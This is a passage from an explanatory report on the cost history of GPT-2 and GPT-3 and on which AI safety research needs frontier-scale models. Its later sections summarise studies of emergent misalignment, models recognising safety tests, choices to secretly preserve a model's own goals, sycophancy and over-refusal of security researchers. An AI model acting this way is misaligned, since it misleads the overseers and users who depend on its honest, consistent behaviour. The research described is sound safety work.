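The real difference may have been much larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extending their curves gives 77 times at 2017 budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. Without that advantage, GPT-3 would have cost about $350 million using the first figure and about $1.6 billion using the second. These are long extrapolations, because the largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the slopes of the two curves by a quarter can change their estimate of the total efficiency gain by a factor of seven or more.

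If the advantage grows like this, a laboratory that could afford only small models would have underrated the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the best ideas may look modest until someone pays to test them at scale. Their comparison counts only operations, so it leaves out the Transformer's better use of parallel chips.

The cards that trained GPT-1 could do 12 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, could do up to 125 trillion because it had special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which keeps fewer digits of each number. At 33% of full speed and $1.50 an hour per card, training GPT-3 on the older cards would have cost $33 million, ten times as much as on V100s under the same assumptions. A thousand of the older cards would have taken two and a half years, longer than the time between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

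More chips cannot fully make up for a lack of text. OpenWebText, a public collection much like the one used to train GPT-2, holds only about nine billion tokens, according to Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. By DeepMind's formula, a model of GPT-3's size trained once on nine billion tokens would have a loss of 2.42, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. A model with a good balance of size and training text could reach 2.42 with about 1/750 of GPT-3's compute, so nearly all of the extra spending would have been wasted. Training on the same text many times would have helped, but less with each pass.

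OpenAI took most of GPT-3's text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that had been growing for about a decade. Without the archive, OpenAI would have had to collect the pages itself. This would probably have delayed GPT-3 by months rather than years, since search companies routinely collected web pages.

**Software for splitting a model.** Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so even the larger, 32-gigabyte V100 could hold a model of only about two billion parameters. Trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, such a model would reach a loss of about 2.22. Using all of GPT-3's compute could bring it close to GPT-3's loss, but would require 26 trillion tokens, nearly 90 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI's engineers worked out for themselves how to split a larger model across GPUs. A team that waited for Nvidia to explain its method in April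 2021 would have started almost a year after GPT-3 came out.

### The same computation in 2014, 2020 and 2026

The table estimates the cost of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in 2014, 2020 and 2026, assuming that every chip runs at 33% of full speed. For 2014 it uses Nvidia's K40, a data-centre GPU, at an assumed rent of $1 an hour, and for 2020 the V100 at Lambda's $1.50. For 2026 it uses the H100 at $2.74, the mid-October figure in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

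| Year | Full speed, trillion operations a second | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 | 66 million | $66 million | 7.5 years |
| 2020 | 125 | 2.1 million | $3.2 million | 88 days |
| 2026 | 990 | 267,000 | $730,000 | 11 days |

As in Lambda's estimate, dividing the computation by a chip's actual speed gives the GPU-hours, and the hourly rent turns those into a cost.

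The price fell about 21-fold in the first six years and about fourfold in the next six. Chips kept getting faster, but demand for AI has kept rental prices high. At $3.53 an hour, the median advertised price that October, the H100 run would cost about $940,000. Newer chips can cost more to use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour. At that price and the same utilization, GPT-3's computation would cost about $1.1 million.

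In 2014 nobody had the Transformer either. On a cautious estimate that the Transformer gave a sevenfold saving, a model as good as GPT-3 would have cost about $475 million in 2014, roughly 150 times its price in 2020. Google could have afforded that, but it would have had no scaling laws to justify the spending, and a thousand GPUs would have taken decades to finish the training.

By 2018, anyone could use the Transformer, rent the chips and download the web archive. Timing can explain why nobody trained GPT-3 in 2014, but not why OpenAI trained such a model before Google did.

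### Why nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005

For the smaller GPT-2, hardware may not have been the obstacle for as long. The blogger Dynomight makes this argument in a 2023 essay, *Why Didn't We Get GPT-2 in 2005?* IBM built BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of the time, for an American nuclear weapons laboratory at a cost of $290 million. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second. Dynomight puts GPT-2's training at about 10^21 FLOP, from four estimates between 1.9 × 10^20 and 2.5 × 10^21. The division gives

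10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) = 3.6 million seconds,

or 41 days.

That assumes the machine ran at full speed. At a third of full speed, and with the higher estimate of 3 × 10^21 FLOP derived from OpenAI's hardware, BlueGene/L would have needed about a year. Even at full speed, it would have needed more than 35 years to train GPT-3.

Researchers in 2005 also lacked the Transformer and many smaller training methods, but Dynomight thinks they might have invented these sooner if they had known what was possible. He imagines survivors of a collapse who have rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remember only that 10^21 FLOP and a lot of text will produce a useful language model. He thinks they would build one well before their computers matched those of 2018.

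Language researchers around 2000 could not plan their work the way the United States planned the moon landings, where the physics was known and it was clear what success would look like. They did not know how to improve their models, what a good one would cost, or how useful it would be, so they took small steps. Cheaper computing let them try larger models, good results attracted people and money, and those people found better methods.

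One of Dynomight's readers objected that there might not have been enough text in 2005. OpenAI found GPT-2's training text through links on Reddit, which opened only that year. The need for a better design is also a larger obstacle than the thought experiment suggests. If an LSTM needed even seven times as much compute, BlueGene/L would have taken most of a year to train it at full speed, and several years at a realistic speed.

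Dynomight's explanation fits the years after 2018 better. The scaling laws replaced some of the guesswork with a forecast, and GPT-3 showed others that a much larger model was worth building. Dynomight concludes that a public demonstration helps competitors more than technical details do. DeepMind finished training Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, as one would expect if he is right.

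### What waiting bought

In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Willison reports that the training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. Training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the cost had fallen about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), he credits better chips, software, algorithms and text together. The hardware figures give a rough idea of how much each mattered. Eight H100s at full speed for 3.04 hours can do at most

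8 × 990 × 10^12 × 10,944 seconds = 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

That is at most about a tenth of Dynomight's figure for GPT-2, less than a thirtieth of the higher estimate, and almost exactly what GPT-1 used. With the methods and training text of 2026, OpenAI's single machine of 2018 could in principle have produced a model as good as GPT-2 in about a month.

Patel and a co-author measured some of these gains separately. They combined training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared how well the resulting models answered test questions. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the two cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and the co-author warn that text quality may matter less for large models, and that many design changes mainly kept the training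 of large models from breaking down.

Schulman believes that "with full hindsight" a few people in 2018 or 2019 could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5, a later model in the series. A 15-fold saving would have cut the cost of GPT-3's computation to about $210,000 at 2020 computing prices, which makes his claim more plausible. But nobody had that hindsight in 2018, and people gained much of it by training larger models.

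Waiting was sensible for a university that only wanted a model as good as GPT-3, though it meant giving up any chance of making the discovery. If the price fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, a $4.6 million run would fit within a $500,000 grant after about two and a half years. In practice, large models took longer to come within that budget, since BLOOM used more than $3 million worth of computing in 2022.

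### What became of OpenAI's other bets

OpenAI made at least three other large bets in these years.

Universe, released in December 2016, was a collection of games and web tasks for training a program to use a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Karpathy worked on the web tasks. He told Patel that the program pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded too rarely to learn anything. It first needed the general knowledge that a language model gets from pre-training. Schulman calls Universe "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early". In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces the idea to November 2015 and says OpenAI's newest model can finally use a computer well enough. He was promoting that model, but companies now sell agents that operate ordinary software.

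OpenAI's robotics team trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, and in October 2019 the hand could solve a Rubik's cube. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said of the hand's 2018 results that she would not have imagined they could make it work, according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*. *Bye Bye Bots* dates the programme's closure to October 2020, five months after GPT-3. The public learned of it the following summer. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, reported co-founder Wojciech Zaremba's explanation that the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that a lack of data held the work back, while other fields had plenty.

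OpenAI's Dota project reached its goal in April 2019, when its program beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI then ended the project. It never became a product, but the experience with large experiments was useful for GPT-3.

Language was one of four large bets, and at first it was not the most expensive. Universe failed because its idea became practical only after the language bet had succeeded. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the projects in that order.

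### Why one success says little about the odds

Suppose twenty laboratories each make one large bet. Such bets succeed either half the time or one time in twenty, and an observer considers the two rates equally likely.

If the observer picks one laboratory in advance and its bet succeeds, the probability that the odds were good rises from 50% to 91%, because success is ten times as likely under the good odds as under the bad ones.

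Now suppose the observer hears about the bets only afterwards, because somebody has written a history of a famous success. With good odds, at least one of the twenty is almost certain to succeed. With bad odds, the chance is still

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

Whether the odds were good or bad, there would very often be a success to write about, so seeing one raises the probability that the odds were good only to 61%. In both cases, the winner would tell much the same story about bold leaders who believed in an idea that others doubted.

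Forecasts have the same problem. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the falling price of computing to predict that the first systems approaching human ability would become feasible in the 2020s. It was a good forecast, but people remember it partly because it came true.

OpenAI's bet on language models was better founded than a draw from twenty, because the scaling laws had forecast a lower loss. The draw is a closer comparison for the abilities that a lower loss might bring, which nobody could forecast.

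Many people were unimpressed by GPT-3 even after seeing its results. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls a consensus that OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of computing on moderate gains in test scores. If later models had not gained more useful abilities, people might now remember GPT-3 much as they remember OpenAI's robot hand.

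## Which safety research needs frontier-scale models

A researcher with eight GPUs cannot train GPT-3 but can still experiment on smaller models. In safety research, such experiments are useful only if their results also hold for frontier-scale models, which are trained with about as much compute as the largest models of their time. Anthropic, an AI company whose founders included leaders of the GPT-3 project, has argued that small models are often not enough for this work.

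### The argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons to do safety research on frontier-scale models. Some of the most serious problems might arise only in systems of nearly human ability, so researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, which a small model does badly. Researchers also need to know how problems and remedies change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models will provide convincing evidence.

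In 2023 nobody could test the first reason, because it concerned systems that did not yet exist. Researchers can test the third by running the same experiment on models of several sizes, and many have since done so.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research requiring large models may speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and at first used it only for safety research. It released Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

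In *Anthropic*, a published note on the essay, Andy Matuschak found this argument unpersuasive. He objected that the company did not discuss incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. *The Checklist*, a later essay by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, shows how the argument can become a reason to keep up with competitors. Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and that a shortage of compute or a botched pre-training run would threaten that work.

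Even if safety researchers need large models, they may not have to build them, because they could study models that other companies have already trained. Anthropic answers that somebody must also put the research into practice quickly, which takes an organisation that builds real systems. That is a reason to have safety researchers inside AI companies, but a weaker reason to found another company.

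Other researchers reply that we can learn a great deal from small models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI has to explain how behaviour develops during training, not just examine finished models. This requires many training runs that differ in one respect, which hardly anyone can afford at the largest scale. University researchers have also done well with models that companies gave away. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers at NeurIPS 2021, about 3% of the conference, that studied or used Google's BERT or its close relatives.

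### Four kinds of access

How much a researcher needs a large model, and what it costs to work on one, depends partly on what the experiment does to the model.

| Access | What the researcher does | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Sends text and reads the answers | Can the model tell a test from ordinary use? |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on chosen examples | Does training on bad code change answers about other subjects? |
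| Reading activations | Records the numbers the model computes as it processes text | Does the model represent a difference that its answers do not show? |
| Controlling pre-training | Chooses the text from the start | Do stories about hostile AI systems affect how a model behaves? |

A company can offer the first two kinds of access without giving away its model. The third requires the model's parameters or help from the company, and the fourth requires training a new model.

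### Querying: can a model recognise a test?

A model that can recognise a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which would make the result misleading. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) measured this ability in 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Each model received 400 prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and had to say which was which.

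Guessing on 400 prompts gives a score of about 50%, though chance can easily move it by five points either way. Accuracy did not rise consistently with model size. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time, the 9-billion model 61%, and the 27-billion model 50.7%. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the 1.5-billion and 3-billion models did no better than chance, and the three largest scored about 60%. Manek used only one wording of the question, so some of these differences may reflect how each model handles that wording.

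In broader safety tests, *aiXamine* (2026) compares models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and finds that safety improves with size up to about 4 billion parameters, with diminishing returns after that. Post-training, the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, made a larger difference. Models with the same base but different post-training often differed more than models from unrelated families. For such tests, a model that fits on one GPU may be adequate.

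Safety problems do not all change in the same direction as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects several published results in which larger models are more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear, including results for Google's PaLM at up to 540 billion parameters. In one of these studies, reliance on language shortcuts in questions about images fell from 27.5% in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 4.7% in one with 72 billion, but visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

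### Fine-tuning: insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-studied case began with a large commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

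The fine-tuned GPT-4o also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology. A second model graded its answers to eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and judged 20% of them misaligned, meaning contrary to human values, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

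They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code and, separately, on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Neither model showed similar misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered, not just the flawed code.

The effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, at about 50%, and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* suggests that this is because a model has to infer a malicious intention from the training examples and apply it elsewhere, which would be surprising in a weak model.

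But Betley and colleagues report that another group soon produced the effect in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. That group replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. The rate still rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

The choice of training examples explains much of the difference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared GPT-4o with 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, compared how the two completed 240 sentences, and repeated the experiment with different random settings. Only two open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned both times. The correlation between model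 size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models tested became misaligned, including the small ones. The correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Small models could therefore show that the effect exists, but only when the training examples were closer to the harmful behaviour being tested. They were still a poor guide to how strong the effect would be in large models.

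Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size at all. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples and tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. If a model misbehaved at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they calculated the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

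A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

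These results are compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's, because the largest model here has 70 billion parameters and their correlation depended mainly on models above 200 billion. Ministral lost almost seven points on general ability tests, so some of its shift in the table may be ordinary damage from fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of it untouched, which may be why almost nothing changed.

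Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the eight original questions. The average rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code was zero. A laboratory with only these eight models and the original examples and questions would probably have concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues followed the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and doubted that it would. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The 671-billion-parameter model showed no clear misalignment up to step 8 of 40, when it had learned more than 93% of the task. Stopping early never worked that well when the training data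 was medical advice.

Smaller models make it easier to check such claims. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. Forty good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Repeating this kind of experiment on a frontier-scale model would cost far more.

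The original discovery did not require building a frontier-scale model. Most of the researchers worked at universities and nonprofit organisations, and they needed only OpenAI's permission to fine-tune GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, could fine-tune a 671-billion-parameter model because its developer had released the parameters.

### Reading activations: where the information sits

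A model's answers may not reveal everything it has computed, so researchers often look inside it with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) built probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. At each layer, they averaged the activations for a set of test-like prompts and for a set of ordinary ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They could then score a new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

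Researchers used probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the probes worked better in larger models, following a power law. If that held, developers could forecast how well future models would recognise tests, much as they forecast loss. But some model families contributed only one or two sizes, and the researchers left out Qwen, whose results did not fit, because they suspected it had seen test material in training.

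Manek included six sizes of Qwen and found no signs that the models had memorised the test prompts when he checked. He scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also includes the results from his query test.

| Model | Best probe score | Position of the best layer | Correct when asked |
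|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 33% of the way through | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
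| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

Neither family follows a power law. Qwen's scores rise, fall and partly recover, while Gemma's fall steadily. Manek did not test exactly the same families as Chaudhary and colleagues, who used the newer Gemma 3. His largest model had 32 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for theirs. His results rule out a law that holds for every family, but a trend across much larger models is still possible.

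The position of the best layer could cause practical trouble. Suppose a company tested a probe on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, found that the last layers worked best, and then read only those layers in the 32-billion-parameter version. It would miss the layers where the signal was strongest. The two Qwen models with the best probe scores also did no better than chance when Manek asked them directly, so a researcher limited to queries would have missed what the probe detected. (A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.)

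Some methods for reading activations have moved successfully from small models to large ones. Sparse autoencoders, a prominent example, are extra networks that break a model's activations down into a much larger set of patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Anthropic's researchers tried them on a one-layer model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, a year later. OpenAI's researchers then used them to investigate emergent misalignment and, according to Betley and colleagues, found that training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on requests unrelated to code.

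The general method carried over, but researchers have to train new autoencoders and interpret the features again for each model. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the developers of one remedy based on such features had tested it on only two models, neither larger than 32 billion parameters. The evidence for a technique that detects misalignment from changes in a model's parameters came only from models with about 7 billion parameters.

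Reading a very large model's activations also takes a lot of hardware, even when the parameters are free. At one byte each, 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. Even without training the model, a researcher needs a larger machine than most university laboratories have.

### Controlling pre-training: what models read about AI

Some questions require training a new model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model behaves worse because its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for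 one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, such as training a successor to follow its developers' goals or secretly training it to preserve the model's own goals.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
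| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Adding good examples made a much larger difference, even in scenarios that the artificial documents had not covered. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But a model that picks the right answer in a two-choice question may act differently when it carries out a long task.

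Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100. At the $2.74 an hour used earlier for 2026, that is about $55,000. The calculation is modest beside GPT-3's:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion = 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 7% of GPT-3's training compute. A university group with a good grant could therefore run this experiment. But using the same prices and assuming that the chips reach 33% of full speed, one model of the size of Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, would cost about $15 million to train. Four versions would cost nearly $60 million, and the organisation would have to use its cluster to train almost the same model four times. Few professors could obtain that much compute, and few company managers would choose to spend it this way.

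Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of training. If that is also true of larger models, a developer could make each version from an existing model for about a tenth of the cost of a full training run.

Researchers cannot assume that a result from small models will hold in larger ones, because the effects of some pre-training methods change with size. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a method that inserts comments about safety into the training text. In models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, it always did better than post-training alone at resisting harmful requests. On a second test, recognising unsafe text, models that had only post-training improved quickly as they grew, though they did not fully catch up. By contrast, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing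 selected words from the training text, so that a model does not learn a subject, became more effective in larger models. Its developers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but still needed fairly large models to measure any effect.

### Results that changed with size

Early work on the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that can follow safety training, found an effect in small models that did not hold for larger ones. Canale describes experiments in which training on human feedback lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. A laboratory with only small models would have concluded that safety training makes models less capable.

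Some remedies become unnecessary in larger models. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that translation and extra processing in English help smaller models handle harmful requests in other languages, but do little for Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

Canale also tried to measure the effect of size directly, and published his plan of analysis before collecting the results. For each safety problem, he asked how much training a model needs to reach a fixed target, and fitted the formula

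B = a × N^α,

where B is the effort, N is the size of the model, and a and α are constants. If α is less than 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model.

Canale fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, the exponent α was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about 11% less effort. For answers that expressed risky dispositions, α was 0.48, or three times the effort. For sycophancy, α was 0.89, or nearly eight times the effort, but this result was too uncertain to show whether effort grows faster or more slowly than model size. He used one training method for each problem and tested the models with two-choice questions, so other methods could give different exponents.

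The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions also rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale shows mathematically why small models can give too low an estimate. Suppose the total effort is

B = 100 × n^0.5 + n^1.2,

where n is size relative to the smallest model. At n = 1 the first term is 100 times the second, and the combined exponent is about 0.51. At n = 1,000 the second term is the larger of the two and the exponent is 0.89. Someone who measured only small models would see the first problem and hardly notice the faster-growing one.

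### When a small model is enough

These experiments suggest that a small model is enough if it clearly shows the behaviour in question, compared with a suitable control, and if the effect changes in a regular way across several sizes of the same family. A small model that does not show the behaviour provides little evidence about larger ones.

By this rule, researchers can use models of a few billion parameters to study how bad medical advice causes broad misbehaviour. They could not have used such models to rule out the effect of insecure code, which appeared consistently only above 200 billion parameters. Manek's results fail the second condition because the trend in one model family does not predict the trend in another. A company that wants to know whether its largest model recognises tests therefore has to examine that model.

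The direction of change across model sizes is more informative than any single measurement. Testing only one small model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the alignment tax, whereas testing a series of sizes showed the tax shrinking and then becoming a benefit. A series is less useful for estimating how strong an effect will be in a model many times larger, since the effort Canale measured grew faster towards the top of his range.

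Researchers can do much of the work of explaining known problems and comparing possible remedies on models that a university can run. They need to test a remedy on a large model at least once before claiming that it works there. The search for undiscovered problems depends most on access to the largest models, but access through queries and fine-tuning may be enough to find problems that show up in a model's answers.

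## How researchers outside the companies get access

Anyone with a credit card can query the leading companies' released models, and anyone with enough hardware can download open-weight models that are several months behind them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began letting a few outside organisations work inside the companies and examine unreleased models. But the companies chose those organisations and can remove evidence from their reports. The main AI laws give university researchers no right to study closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private.

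| Route | Who qualifies | Cost to the researcher | Who can withdraw it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Most customers | Usage fees, sometimes covered by credits | The company or a government | No view of parameters, activations or training data |
| Open-weight models | Anyone | Hardware | Nobody, once the researcher has a copy | Several months behind the best closed models |
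| Public computing | Researchers with an approved project | None | The funding agency | Too small for frontier-scale training |
| Government testing | Staff of the institute | None | The company or a government | Outsiders may never see the results |
| Work inside a company | People the company selects | None | The company | The company can restrict publication |
| Legal duties | Regulators and their experts | None | Lawmakers | Little reach over models used only internally |

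### Queries and researcher programmes

Researchers can get some queries free. People at universities and other research organisations can apply for up to $1,000 in OpenAI credits, according to the company's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The credits last 12 months and work only with models the public can already use. Larger programmes mostly serve scientists who want to use AI as a tool, not to study it. OpenAI has offered free ChatGPT accounts to as many as 100,000 academics, R&D World reported in July 2026. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits for a scientific project and, under the programme's rules, chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion".

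In early 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to do more than query a model. An auditor who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat its safeguards, instead of guessing. The auditor can also look for warning signs in the activations, or fine-tune the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally does not show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the developer's code, data and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It found that outsiders could often still only query models, and only for as long as the developer allowed it.

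Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed a compromise in 2023. A company would keep a model's parameters private but give approved researchers a special interface that let them do more than ordinary customers, such as fine-tune the model or keep using one fixed version of it. Fixed versions matter because a company can change a model between experiments, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Companies have adopted part of this idea. Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, but ordinary customers still cannot read its activations.

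Testers also risk losing their accounts or being sued, because trying to defeat a model's safeguards can break the company's terms of use. A 2024 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute called for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish people who test models in good faith. At the time, only a small group chosen by the companies had legal permission to do this testing. Some companies protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues repeated the request. Because different companies' models often share flaws, they also proposed a standard report form and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer.

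Safeguards can stop legitimate work too. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers who left OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for open-weight ones, some of them Chinese, because the American models refused too many of their requests.

A government can also cut off access. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that officials then let a small group of security and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. A safety researcher using Fable 5 in an experiment would have had to stop, whatever their university or nationality.

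### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a researcher who has downloaded it. The researcher can fine-tune it, read its activations and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same parameters. The main drawback is that open-weight models are not as good as the best closed ones.

How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind on its general index of ability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for skills used in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimated four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on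 private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have trained on some of the public questions, deliberately or not.

These estimates compare open models with publicly available closed models. Companies often have stronger models they have not released, so open models are further behind those, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

For many safety experiments, a model from several months ago is recent enough. But results from one family of models often don't hold in another, as Manek found with Qwen and Gemma, so a researcher may learn little about Claude from an experiment on an open Chinese model. Most developers of open-weight models publish only the finished parameters. A researcher who wants to know when a behaviour appeared during training also needs the training text and versions of the model saved during training, which only a few projects, such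 as Pythia and Apertus, provide.

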